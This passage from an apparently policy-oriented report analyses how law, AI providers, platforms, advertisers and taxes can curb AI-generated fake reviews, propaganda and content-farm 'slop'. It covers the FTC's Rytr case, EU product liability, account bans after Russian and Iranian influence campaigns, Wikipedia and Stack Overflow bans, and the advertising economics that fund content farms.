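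The rule does not penalise a shop merely for hosting other people's fake reviews. The shop may well be the party that can prevent them at the lowest cost, since it can see who bought the product and which accounts post hundreds of reviews. But a shop that risked a $53,000 penalty for every fake it missed might delete many honest reviews or stop hosting reviews.

The FTC also brought a case against Rytr, an AI writing service with a feature for generating testimonials and reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the feature turned a few words from the user into detailed reviews with specifics the user had never supplied. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them. The commission voted three to two to bring the case, on the grounds that Rytr was giving its customers the means to deceive shoppers. In December 2024 it finalized an order banning Rytr from selling any service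 dedicated to generating reviews.

The two dissenting commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, objected that the complaint did not identify any fake review that had been posted. They also argued that an honest customer could use the feature to draft a genuine review, and that the possibility of misuse should not make a tool illegal. Ferguson became the FTC's chairman in January 2025. The FTC set the order aside that December, after a review that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had called for. It concluded that the complaint had not established a violation of the law and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

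A subscriber who generates 10,000 reviews cannot be describing personal experience, and Rytr could easily have noticed this. But the order also took the feature away from honest customers. Limiting the number of reviews per account and requiring users to supply the facts themselves would have barely affected honest uses. Neither the order nor a limit would have reduced the supply of fake reviews much, because general chatbots can write them too.

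### The EU's new rules on defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively hard to prove. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

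The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover reputational harm or purely financial losses, and only individuals can claim. The Munich publishers could not have used it. A falsely accused councillor could not claim for a damaged reputation, though one who developed diagnosed depression might try to claim for that.

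It is uncertain whether the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers text, even when a reader is physically injured. Its preamble states that information, such as the content of e-books, is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in 2021 under the previous directive. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have written minutes. A reader who did so had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

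If a chatbot gave the same advice, its provider could argue that the answer was only information. The victim could reply that the chatbot is software and that giving dangerous answers can make it defective. The victim's argument seems stronger than it was against the newspaper, because the directive expressly covers software and a provider controls how its system behaves. No court has yet decided the point.

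In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over harm from AI. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. Claims for damaged reputations therefore remain mostly a matter for national law, as they were in Munich.

### The case against wider liability

A provider can avoid making false statements about people by refusing to say anything about them. In *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, Manic (2026) expects liability to make AI search tools cautious, so that they stop naming businesses whose identity or record is ambiguous. If a provider earns one cent from each answer about a real person, and one answer in a million leads to a $50,000 payout, the expected payout is five cents per answer. The provider would do better to refuse all such questions, even though the people who asked may have valued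 the other 999,999 answers at far more than a cent each.

Much of this pressure would disappear if providers were liable only for false claims they left uncorrected after a complaint. The Munich court suggested that a duty to check might begin only when someone points out a possible violation, but it did not need to decide this because the publishers had already complained. Google argued at the hearing that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search, but the judges noted that it had offered no evidence.

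A complaints system can also lead providers to delete too much. A builder convicted of fraud could object to an accurate summary of the conviction, and the provider's cheapest response would be to remove the summary without checking it. The law could reduce this risk by requiring complainants to identify the false statement and explain why it is false, and by giving the provider time to compare the statement with its sources. It could also penalise people who complain in bad faith.

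Small firms may be unable to afford lawsuits even when they win. If defending a case costs $200,000, a company with 100 million users spends a fifth of a cent per user, while one with 10,000 users spends $20 per user. Volokh and another legal scholar, Jane Bambauer, discuss a possible wave of costly litigation in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026). Wide liability could therefore give the largest AI companies, which can afford to defend themselves, an advantage over smaller rivals.

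An exemption for small firms would leave their victims without compensation, and it might encourage large companies to offer risky services through small ones. Insurance and the early dismissal of weak cases would help small firms without removing their reason to be careful. Adams points out that American federal courts already demand more from a plaintiff at the start of a case than Delaware's courts do. The stricter standard saves innocent defendants money, but it can also defeat the claim of a genuine victim who needs the company's internal records to prove fault.

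Zhang objects more broadly that regulators tend to overreact to new technologies and that competition among sources of information can correct many of a chatbot's errors. Chatbots compete with one another and with newspapers, search engines and other outlets, so one that often misleads its users may lose them to a more accurate rival. People can also compare its answers with what they read elsewhere. Zhang therefore considers licensing, bans on certain content and mandatory responses to complaints unnecessary, and prefers transparency, traceability and audits that help users choose.

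Competition works best against false claims about things that many people care about and can easily check, such as the date of an election. It protects a local business far less, because few outlets have any reason to report that a solar contractor has not been sued. Potential customers who read a search engine's false summary may hire somebody else and never discover the mistake. The contractor loses the sale, but the customers lose little and so have no reason to abandon the search engine.

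Zhang accepts liability in some cases. Markets can always fail, in Zhang's view, and courts should step in when a plaintiff shows tangible harm, not just a hypothetical risk. Wolf River's cancelled contracts would meet that test if the company can prove that Google's text caused the cancellations.

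## Rules set by model providers and platforms

Providers and platforms can act against harmful text without a lawsuit. A provider can close the account of someone who generates fake reviews, and a platform can delete the reviews or show them to fewer people. Neither has to prove that anyone suffered a loss, so their rules can cover filler articles and other text that harms each reader too little to sue over. But they decide how strictly to enforce those rules, and strict enforcement often costs them money.

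### What providers forbid

A provider's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its models. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Twenty-six of the policies explicitly prohibited misinformation or disinformation, and nine restricted political content. Developers rarely disclosed how they enforced these rules.

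OpenAI used to check some uses in advance. Developers had to register their applications, and early rules forbade tools that generated tweets. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) shows that the company dropped registration on 9 November 2022, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, and began to rely on automated and manual monitoring. This replaced a check before publication with a penalty afterwards, which works only if OpenAI detects the misuse.

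The version of OpenAI's rules in force since 20 November 2026 bans spam, fraud, deceit, impersonation and political campaigning. The campaigning rule applies to every user, so even an unpaid enthusiast may not use OpenAI's models to produce campaign messages at scale. The EU's labelling law, by contrast, exempts people acting in a personal capacity.

Anthropic's new policy took effect on 12 November. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that it prohibits fake reviews, fake accounts and networks of sites built to influence search results and AI answers. The policy also drops an older requirement for human review and disclosure when customers automatically generate content for publication. A content farm that publishes accurate filler under its own name may therefore face fewer restrictions than before, as long as it isn't trying to manipulate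 search results.

### How providers find and ban accounts

Misuse is hard to find because it is rare among ordinary conversations. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.002% of them, or one in 50,000, contained requests that broke the company's election rules. A classifier that caught every such request and wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 of the other conversations would still raise about 50 false alarms for each real violation, so someone would have to look further before closing an account.

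Anthropic nevertheless bans many accounts. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025. A Chinese technology report, 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), gives a total of 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many. These totals cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic does not offer its products, so they don't show how many of the banned customers were producing harmful text.

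Providers can also lose high-paying customers when they enforce their rules. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The company warned investors that tighter restrictions could slow its growth.

### The Russian and Iranian campaigns

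On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two propaganda campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes in unusual detail what a provider can see and how little banning accounts can undo.

The Russian operators ran a supposed research institute, the Social Research Center, whose leader they had invented. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they recruited people in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The recruits produced much of the centre's material themselves, while the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write progress reports for their superiors and sometimes to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

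Some of the fakes drew political responses. In a fake recording from May 2026, a water company employee claimed that Bolivia's government was about to cut off the water supply to La Paz, and the government had to deny it. The operators also said they posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet reported on one event, a Polish outlet took up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

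The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. About a dozen outlets carried nearly 100 of the articles, most of them about the war between the United States and Iran. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies.

OpenAI rates the impact of influence campaigns from 1 to 6, and few score above 2. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4. The ratings cover each campaign as a whole, and most of the Russian work did not involve AI-generated material. The low-effort, high-volume part of the Iranian campaign reached hardly anyone. Its articles did better because they reached an existing outlet's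 readers, though many of them drew little reaction too. Reaching those readers depended on persuading an editor, and the model mainly helped by producing prose good enough to do that.

A provider can see drafts, instructions and internal reports that a social network never receives. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians' use of AI as a shortcut helped get them caught. But the earliest Iranian article OpenAI found dated from July 2025, 15 months before the announcement. The bans also did not remove anything already published. The outlet Middle East Monitor took down its pages for the fake authors, but posts by another fake author stayed up in the community section of the American site Daily Kos. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes an earlier case in which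 a front think tank's website remained online after OpenAI banned the accounts linked to it.

### What a ban cannot reach

People banned by one provider can open another account or move to another provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write instructions for other companies' video models. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, but the operators connected through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. Providers can make it harder to return or switch providers by warning one another, and Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it shares intelligence with the authorities and industry partners where appropriate.

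No provider can ban someone from a model that runs on that person's own computer. Twelve of the 30 developers in Klyman's comparison let people download their main model. The licence may still forbid spam, but the developer doesn't see what the user types and has no account to close. The developer could sue for breach of the licence if it found out about the spam.

For a content farm, a ban mostly adds a small amount to the cost of production. If replacing a banned account costs $20 and the farm makes $0.18 on each article, as in the first section, a ban makes the account unprofitable only if it comes within the first 111 articles. A ban after 10,000 articles adds a fifth of a cent to the cost of each one. Bans probably do more against a propaganda team that needs fluent text in a foreign language, because they disrupt its working routine, but even then they mainly delay its work.

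### What platforms' rules look like

Platforms can stop text from reaching readers regardless of which model produced it. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), the broadest survey of their rules, covers the published policies of 40 popular social media platforms, collected between April and June 2025. Twenty-seven had explicit rules on AI-generated content. The other 13 had only general rules, which still apply to it.

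Twenty-five platforms extended existing bans on things like scams and impersonation to AI-generated content, which was the most common approach. Eighteen had rules or systems for disclosure and labels. Only five restricted AI-generated content that broke no other rule, and six limited how people could earn money from it. Seventeen offered users some education about AI-generated content or some control over how much of it they saw. These counts are more than a year old and are based on what platforms promised, which may differ from what they did.

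The rules differ in how much a platform has to know before it can apply them.

| Kind of rule | Example | What the platform has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Yelp forbids using AI to draft or revise reviews | Whether a model helped to write the text |
| Label | Pixiv requires one if AI did all or most of the work | How much of the work a model did |
| Limit on volume | Amazon caps the number of new books per account | How many items an account has posted |
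| Lower ranking | Medium does not promote fully generated articles | Whether a model wrote the text, though a mistake is easier to reverse |
| User control | Medium's readers can ask to see less of a kind of story | Nothing, since the reader decides |

A limit on volume is the easiest to apply, but it restricts a prolific human writer as much as a spammer. A ban requires the most evidence, and platforms disagree on what it should cover. Medium lets authors use AI for grammar and outlines without disclosing it, whereas Yelp's ban includes using AI to revise text.

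### Bans on Wikipedia and Stack Overflow

Wikipedia's volunteers had to deal with AI-generated articles early because anyone can create a page, which others then have to check. Researchers at Princeton University estimated that about 5% of roughly 3,000 English articles created in August 2024 had been made with AI. Some promoted a business or a political cause. Volunteers normally discuss a deletion for about a week, so a page generated in a minute could occupy several people for days.

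In August 2025, the English Wikipedia's editors adopted a rule that lets them nominate articles they suspect are AI-generated for speedy deletion, without the usual discussion. They look for signs such as a sentence addressed to the chatbot's user or references that do not exist. The risk to honest writers is low, since few people invent a reference by accident, but the rule does not catch anyone who removes these signs first. Ilyas Lebleu, who founded a volunteer group that cleans up such articles, called the rule a "band-aid".

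The editors went further in March 2026 and prohibited the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content. People may still use them to copyedit their own writing and to translate articles from Wikipedias in other languages. These exceptions are sensible, but software cannot reliably tell a permitted translation from a forbidden article, so editors also rely on their own reading. An automatic filter has recorded possible AI-generated edits since December 2025, and since September 2026 Wikipedia's editing page has warned people who paste in text containing hidden data from a chatbot. People see the warning before volunteers have to do any work, and it is not an accusation, but someone determined to break the rule can ignore it. There appears to be no count comparable to the Princeton one for the months since the ban.

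Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, banned AI-generated answers in December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release. The ban now also covers AI-assisted text and applies everywhere except users' own profiles. Gao and colleagues quote the site's reasoning that anyone who wanted a chatbot's answer could have asked a chatbot. Users report suspected violations as plagiarism to volunteer moderators, who can delete answers and suspend accounts.

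In 2023 the company and its volunteers disagreed about how to enforce the ban. The company believed moderators were suspending honest users on weak evidence, and told them to stop removing most answers on suspicion of AI use. Many moderators went on strike that June, arguing that wrong but plausible answers would overrun the site. They returned in August after the two sides agreed on what kinds of evidence moderators could use. Both sides had a point, since detectors at the time made many mistakes, and a ban has little effect if moderators can't enforce it without proof.

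### Google's rule on mass production and Amazon's limit

Google Search allows AI-generated pages, but in March 2024 it introduced a policy against "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than to help users. The policy applies whether people, software or both produce the pages. Google enforces it through automated systems and human reviewers, who can lower a site's ranking or remove the site from the results. If a reviewer penalises a site, its owner can fix the problem and ask for another review.

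Google's penalty can fall on a whole site, so it works better against content farms than a fine for each article would. The policy also spares small publishers such as a rabbit breeder who had a chatbot write a single page. Its weakness is that it depends on a publisher's main purpose, which Google has to infer from the pages. A large site with thin but useful pages may look much like a content farm.

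Google said in April 2024 that this policy and a set of changes to its ranking systems had together reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%. That would be a large effect, but the company measured it by its own definition of quality, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. In their web study, Visokay and colleagues found that production kept accelerating, but they counted pages whether or not anyone could find them through a search engine.

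In September 2023, Amazon's self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, capped new titles at three a day per account and said that publishers could ask for an exception. It also began requiring authors to tell Amazon about AI-generated text, images and translations, but not about work that AI had only helped to edit. Amazon did not pass this information on to shoppers, so it could help the company's own checks but not readers choosing a book.

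Amazon's limit of three books a day burdens almost no honest writer, because no human author needs to publish nearly that many. It still allows 1,095 titles a year per account. Someone with 10,000 generated books would need more than nine years to publish them through one account, but only 11 months through ten. How well the limit works therefore depends on how well Amazon checks who owns each account. Amazon does not appear to have published figures on how many books the limit has kept out.

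### Why platforms enforce some rules and neglect others

A platform funded by advertising usually earns money from generated posts the same way it does from other posts. Suppose that a post brings in $0.20, and that a moderator who earns $20 an hour needs 30 seconds to judge it. Reviewing the post costs about 17 cents and removing it loses the 20 cents in revenue, so the platform gains only if the post would have cost it more than 37 cents by annoying readers or advertisers. This calculation excludes the time wasted by readers who complain but stay.

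Many platforms also promote generative AI themselves. Gao and colleagues found that 17 of the 40 platforms offered their users generative tools, including 14 with tools for creative content and seven with tools for business customers such as advertisers. Ten used generative AI to summarise users' content or add their own. Quora, for example, posted generated answers to some of its users' questions. Such a company can still act against deception, but a strict limit on generated content would discourage people from using a feature the company has paid to build.

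The five platforms with restrictions of their own were Medium, Pixabay, SoundCloud, Stack Overflow and Yelp, which mostly depend on creative work or first-hand knowledge. Restaurant reviews, for example, are of little use if the reviewers never visited the restaurant. Medium sells subscriptions to readers, who can cancel if the articles get worse, so poor text reduces its revenue more directly than it does for a site that sells advertising.

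Platforms also tend to act when the people who check content have power over the rules. Wikipedia's editors write their own policies and have to deal with every bad draft, and one reviewer described being "flooded non-stop" with them. Stack Overflow's volunteers did not control the policy, but the company needed their unpaid work, so their strike had some force. Moderators employed by a social network have no comparable say.

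### Wrongful removals and appeals

Anthropic's figures show how hard it is to measure wrongful bans. In the first half of 2026 it received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed, up from about 3% in the previous half-year. If everyone it wrongly banned appealed and won, the error rate would be 0.4% of all bans. If people who did not appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, the rate would be about 11%, or about 1.2 million bans. The true rate is probably nearer 0.4%, because a spammer with hundreds of accounts has little reason to appeal, but nobody outside the company can check.

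Anthropic's new policy may lead to more enforcement mistakes. Rijo points out that the old policy allowed the company to act when it learned of a violation, whereas the new one requires only a suspicion. Acting sooner limits what a propagandist can produce before being banned. But a mistaken suspension could harm a business that has built its product on Claude more than the fines discussed earlier would. The new policy reduces this risk somewhat by adding warnings and limits on use to the list of possible penalties.

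Platforms explain little about how users can appeal decisions about AI-generated content. Gao and colleagues found that only Reddit and X mentioned appeals when discussing the removal of such content, and only Pinterest and Vimeo let people contest a mistaken AI label. Ordinary appeal procedures usually cover removals as well, so users of other platforms may still be able to appeal. But an accusation of using a model is harder to contest than a spam removal, because the user has to show how they wrote the post rather than argue about what it says, and few people keep drafts of posts such as restaurant reviews.

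Ranking a post lower does less damage than a ban when the platform is wrong, which is partly why Medium and Yelp rely on it. However, a lower ranking is harder to contest. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users reasons when they demote a post for breaking the rules. Elsewhere, a writer may notice only a drop in readers.

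## Taking the profit out: advertising, payouts, fees and taxes

A content farm publishes for money, so it will stop if publishing no longer pays. Advertisers and platforms can lower the revenue per reader (r in the publishing condition), and a fee or tax can raise the cost of each piece (c). Neither approach requires proving that an article is false or identifying who is behind it.

### How a page view becomes a payout

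Most websites that carry advertising sell the space through automated auctions, known as programmatic advertising, and never deal with the advertisers. When a reader opens a page, code on the page sends a request to an advertising exchange. The exchange passes the page's address and some information about the reader to software that bids on behalf of many advertisers. The winning advertiser's ad appears, usually before the page has finished loading. The advertiser pays the firm that runs its bidding software, each intermediary takes a share, and the site's owner receives the rest.

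Advertisers in these auctions usually choose an audience and a price rather than a particular page. The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), an American trade body, studied records of $123 million in spending by 21 of its members between September 2022 and January 2023. It reported that the average campaign ran on 44,000 websites (ANA, 2023). No marketing department can check that many, so a company can easily pay for an ad on a page where it would be embarrassed to appear.

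Each ad earns a site very little. In the first quarter of 2026, advertisers paid an average of $3.58 per thousand ads in open auctions, and intermediaries took about 26% of spending, according to ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026). That would leave a site with about $2.65 per thousand ads, or a little over a quarter of a cent each. The average includes ads in television apps, so an ordinary website may get less. Two ads per reader would bring in roughly the half a cent assumed in the first section.

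PPC Land's *AI slop wins premium grades 70% of the time* mentions AutoBait, a network of more than 200 sites that produced clickbait for about $2.25 an article. If each reader brings in half a cent, such an article covers its cost after 450 readers, while the two-cent article described in the first section needs four.

Many content farms pay to bring in visitors. *Explaining made-for-advertising* (Rijo, 2026) describes sites that buy visitors cheaply, usually through clickbait ads elsewhere, and then show them as many ads as possible, using slideshows, crowded layouts and ads that refresh themselves. The industry calls these "made for advertising" (MFA) sites. Suppose a visitor costs two cents and sees ten ads, which together earn the site 2.65 cents. The site makes 0.65 cents per visitor and recovers the $2.25 after about 350 visitors.

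If advertising prices then fell by a quarter, the site would lose money on every visitor it bought. The article that cost two cents and gets 40 free readers from a search engine stays profitable until its advertising revenue falls by 90%. Sites that buy their traffic are therefore much easier for advertisers to put out of business than sites that rank well in search results.

### The brands that pay for content farms

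NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sites, had identified 3,006 AI content farms by March 2026. The number had more than doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 a month. Pangram's software flags sites with a substantial share of generated text, and NewsGuard's analysts remove the false positives. A site counts as a content farm only if it also does not disclose its use of AI and looks as if people wrote it.

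In October 2025 one of these sites, News 24, reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to stop sponsoring the Super Bowl if the rapper Bad Bunny performed there. Coca-Cola was not a sponsor. The false story carried ads for Expedia, AT&T, GoDaddy and other large companies.

Brands' ads have funded AI-generated news sites for years. In 2023, when NewsGuard had counted only 217 such sites, it found 393 ads from 141 major brands on 55 of them, according to MediaPost's *Study Finds AI News Sites Proliferating, Underwritten By Blue-Chip Advertisers*. Google had served 356 of those ads. Google also brings such sites readers. The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information* reports that content farms appear in Google News and Google Discover. Google could hurt these sites more by refusing to place ads on them than 141 brands could by acting separately, much as cutting off payment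 services hurt spammers.

NewsGuard counts content farms and also sells a list of them. Buyers on advertising platforms such as The Trade Desk can use the list to avoid these sites before they bid, and brands can license it directly. The company therefore benefits if advertisers think the problem is large. Its count could still be accurate, but an outside check would be useful because the count depends on how hard NewsGuard looks as well as on how many sites exist.

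The list also gives content farms a reason to label their articles. A farm that clearly disclosed its AI use would no longer meet NewsGuard's definition, and keeping its advertisers could be worth far more than avoiding the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of turnover. But the list can do little to deter sites that don't need advertising revenue. NewsGuard has linked 358 of the 3,006 sites, about one in eight, to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation.

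DoubleVerify, which sells advertising measurement, has also found rapid growth. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*, report that pages of low-quality AI content sent 184 million requests for ads in January 2026 and 834 million in September. A request only offers space for sale, so these figures measure supply, not income. In the second quarter there were more than five times as many such sites as a year earlier, but traffic to them had only quadrupled, so average traffic per site had fallen by at least a fifth.

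### Pages that pass every test

The best estimate of what advertisers spend on these pages comes from the Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG, 2026), an industry body that worked with the ANA. TAG defines "AI slop" as low-value, mass-produced content that AI generates for profit with little or no human input, originality or value to an audience. It excludes articles that a person has edited and added a perspective to. By this definition, 1.3% to 2.4% of programmatic spending on the open web went to slop in early 2026. If the market is still about the $88 billion that MediaPost reported in 2023, that is $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion a year.

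Slop did better than other pages on the measures that advertisers normally use to judge quality. Bots and other invalid traffic made up 0.05% of its traffic, compared with 0.32% elsewhere, and a slightly larger share of its ads was visible on the screen. Advertisers also paid more for it, at $7.08 per thousand ads that passed the checks, compared with $6.15 elsewhere. The checks exist to catch fraud and hidden ads, so a content farm with real visitors and visible ads passes them.

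Advertisers might reasonably not care who wrote a page if its readers go on to buy their products. Integral Ad Science, another company that sells a blocking tool, reported that ads had a 49% higher success rate away from slop, according to PPC Land. That would give advertisers a financial reason to leave slop sites, unless the figure is mostly salesmanship. In that case they have only their reputations to protect, and few readers of a recipe site will blame the brands that advertise on it.

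An advertiser can block known content farms or buy only from publishers it trusts. Blocking always lags behind, because a farm can register a new web address for a few dollars. A list of trusted publishers works better, since TAG found practically no slop on well-known publishers' sites. But only about one in 27 ads on unknown sites appeared beside slop, so an advertiser that abandoned those sites would withdraw about 26 other ads for each one it took from slop. Some of the money for those ads would have gone to small, honest publishers.

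### Did advertisers leave after 2023?

The ANA's study of 2022–23 first brought MFA sites to wide attention. Marketing Brew's *ANA report finds that only around a third of ad dollars reach* (2023) gives a final estimate that 15% of spending, or about $10 billion, went to these sites. The ANA advised its members to exclude them unless they specifically wanted them, and later measurements suggest that many members excluded them.

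| Period | MFA share of spending | Whose spending |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 to January 2023 | 15% | 21 advertisers, open web only |
| January to May 2024 | 4% | 11 advertisers |
| 2025 | 0.4% to 0.6% | 21 to 35 advertisers, including television apps |
| January to March 2026 | 1.1% | 66 advertisers, with nearly half the spending on television apps |

The table overstates the fall because the later figures include television apps, which are not websites. Websites received 42.3% of the spending in early 2026. If all the MFA spending was on websites, it made up about 2.6% of website spending, still far below 15%. The advertisers also changed between periods, and companies that volunteer to have their spending examined are probably more careful than most. In January 2024, Adalytics' *Are Amazon and other ad tech vendors serving ANA members’ ads* (2024) still found ads for Neutrogena and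 Hershey's on MFA sites.

Even so, large advertisers in the ANA's programme very probably cut their spending on these sites. The ANA credits press coverage of its study for the cut, according to MediaPost's *Yippee-Ki-Yay, MFA*. Over the same period, the average number of websites and apps per campaign fell from 44,000 to 23,000. Cutting this spending required no new law and saved the advertisers money, which makes it one of the more successful uses of market pressure against low-quality content.

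The improvement has since stalled or reversed. The MFA share fell to a low of 0.39% in the third quarter of 2025, according to ANA (2025), but rose to 1.1% two quarters later. ANA (2026) names AI slop as an emerging type of MFA. Fiducia's *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), the second-quarter release, gives no MFA share, so it is unclear whether the rise continued. Tools built to avoid MFA sites should catch most slop, because TAG found that 88% of it also counted as MFA.

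Averages hide large differences between advertisers. In TAG's data, one advertiser spent 0.11% of its ad spending on slop and another spent 13.84%. A few careless companies can keep a content farm in business after careful ones leave, especially when an article costs two cents. This may be why the number of farms kept growing even as ANA members spent much less on MFA sites than in 2023.

### Platforms that pay creators directly

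A platform that pays creators can remove the profit more directly than an advertiser can, because it knows which account receives the money. YouTube's Partner Programme, which shares advertising revenue with creators, does not pay for mass-produced or repetitive videos, whether people or AI made them. YouTube applies this rule to whole channels, so a content farm can lose its income from thousands of videos in one decision.

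DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* shows how much can get past such rules. The Digital Forensic Research Lab, which investigates online deception, found 26 channels that mixed real news about the war in Ukraine and other conflicts with invented events. In January 2026, one falsely reported that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv. The channels used LLM-written scripts, synthetic voices and sometimes synthetic presenters. Some video descriptions still contained a chatbot's suggestions for further edits.

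Together the channels had more than 1.8 billion views, over a billion of them on a single channel. These are lifetime totals, and DFRLab suspects the operators took over some older channels in 2025, so some of the views may be of earlier videos. On 23 March 2026, 23 of the 26 channels were still active.

DFRLab saw ads on the videos but could not tell whether the operators received any of the revenue. YouTube also runs ads on channels outside the Partner Programme and keeps the money. If the videos earned $1 per thousand views, 1.8 billion views would bring in $1.8 million. If YouTube refuses to share that revenue, it removes the operators' motive but keeps its own, so a rule on payouts works better if YouTube also stops recommending the videos or selling ads on them.

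Deezer, a French music streaming service, labels fully AI-generated tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, published in October 2026, it reports receiving nearly 90,000 of these tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. They account for only 1% to 3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, usually meaning that software played the tracks to collect royalties. If the same rate applied now, people playing AI-generated tracks would account for as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams on the service.

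AI-generated music therefore makes up a large share of Deezer's uploads but very little of what its customers listen to. The comparison is a little unfair, because new tracks compete with decades of older music and most new human recordings also attract few listeners. In spring 2026, RightsTech's *Taxing the Slop* gave Deezer's figures as 75,000 AI-generated tracks uploaded a day and less than 3% of streams. These uploads have since risen by about a fifth, with no clear rise in listening.

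Uploads continue because they cost almost nothing, and because many uploaders are not looking for listeners. For them, the relevant part of r is the royalty on a fake stream. A service can reduce that royalty to zero by detecting fake streams and withholding payment, without judging the music or harming honest musicians. Some software projects have used the cruder method of ending payments for everyone by dropping their rewards for reporting bugs, which also removes an incentive for honest researchers.

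### A tax on companies or a tax on volume

Platforms and advertisers act mainly on harms that cost them money. A tax can also cover harm to other people. In the 1920s the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed that anyone who causes an externality should pay a tax equal to the harm. The filler article in the first section wasted 50 minutes of other people's time. If an hour of that time is worth $10, the tax would be $8.33. With two cents in production costs, the publisher would post the article only if it brought in more than $8.35, so it would not post an article that earns 20 cents.

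For this to work, a publisher has to pay more when it publishes more. The best-known proposal for a tax on slop doesn't work this way. In *The Slop Tax, a Brief Introduction*, Mike Pepi suggests that AI companies worth more than about $1 billion pay around 1% of their market value each year to a public trust for artists, researchers and cultural institutions. Pepi expects this to raise $200 billion a year. At 1%, that would require companies worth $20 trillion in total, and Pepi defines AI companies broadly, including media companies that publish with AI. The tax would also apply to platforms that do nothing to stop slop.

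Under this plan, a company worth $1 trillion would owe about $10 billion whether its customers generated a billion articles or none. One more article adds nothing to the bill, so the company has no reason to charge more for it. Even if the company recovered the levy by raising all its prices by 10%, the two-cent article would cost 2.2 cents, and the profit on it would fall only from 18 cents to 17.8.

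Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish taxes that correct harmful behaviour from those that redistribute gains or pay for regulators. These aims can conflict, because a corrective tax brings in less money as the harm shrinks, while a cultural trust needs a steady income. Pepi's levy is better suited to paying for culture than to reducing slop. Pepi also mentions a version that a state could collect on each sale or prompt, which would make additional use more expensive.

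RightsTech, a newsletter about copyright and technology, prefers a levy on how much producers generate. Nobody would have to decide which articles are good, because the levy would treat volume as the harm. To stop the article with 40 readers, the levy would have to exceed 18 cents. If an article is about 1,000 tokens long and the provider pays the levy on everything its models write, that comes to $180 per million tokens. The provider would then owe $1.80 a day, or $657 a year, for someone who receives 20 chatbot answers of 500 tokens each day, even if that person publishes none of them.

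A levy on generation would therefore fall mostly on private use, which doesn't waste other readers' time. A charge for publishing fits the harm better, and a platform could introduce one without a new law. Suppose a platform lets each account post ten items a month free and charges 20 cents for each additional item. A farm that posts 10,000 articles in a month would owe $1,998. Its $200 in production costs would bring the total to $2,198, more than its $2,000 in revenue. Almost all ordinary users would pay nothing.

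The farm could get round the charge by opening more accounts, as with Amazon's limit on new books. A farm with its own website doesn't need a platform to publish, so a tax authority would have to collect the charge from it directly. Charging by the article would also encourage farms to merge ten short articles into one long page.

### Definition, measurement and relocation

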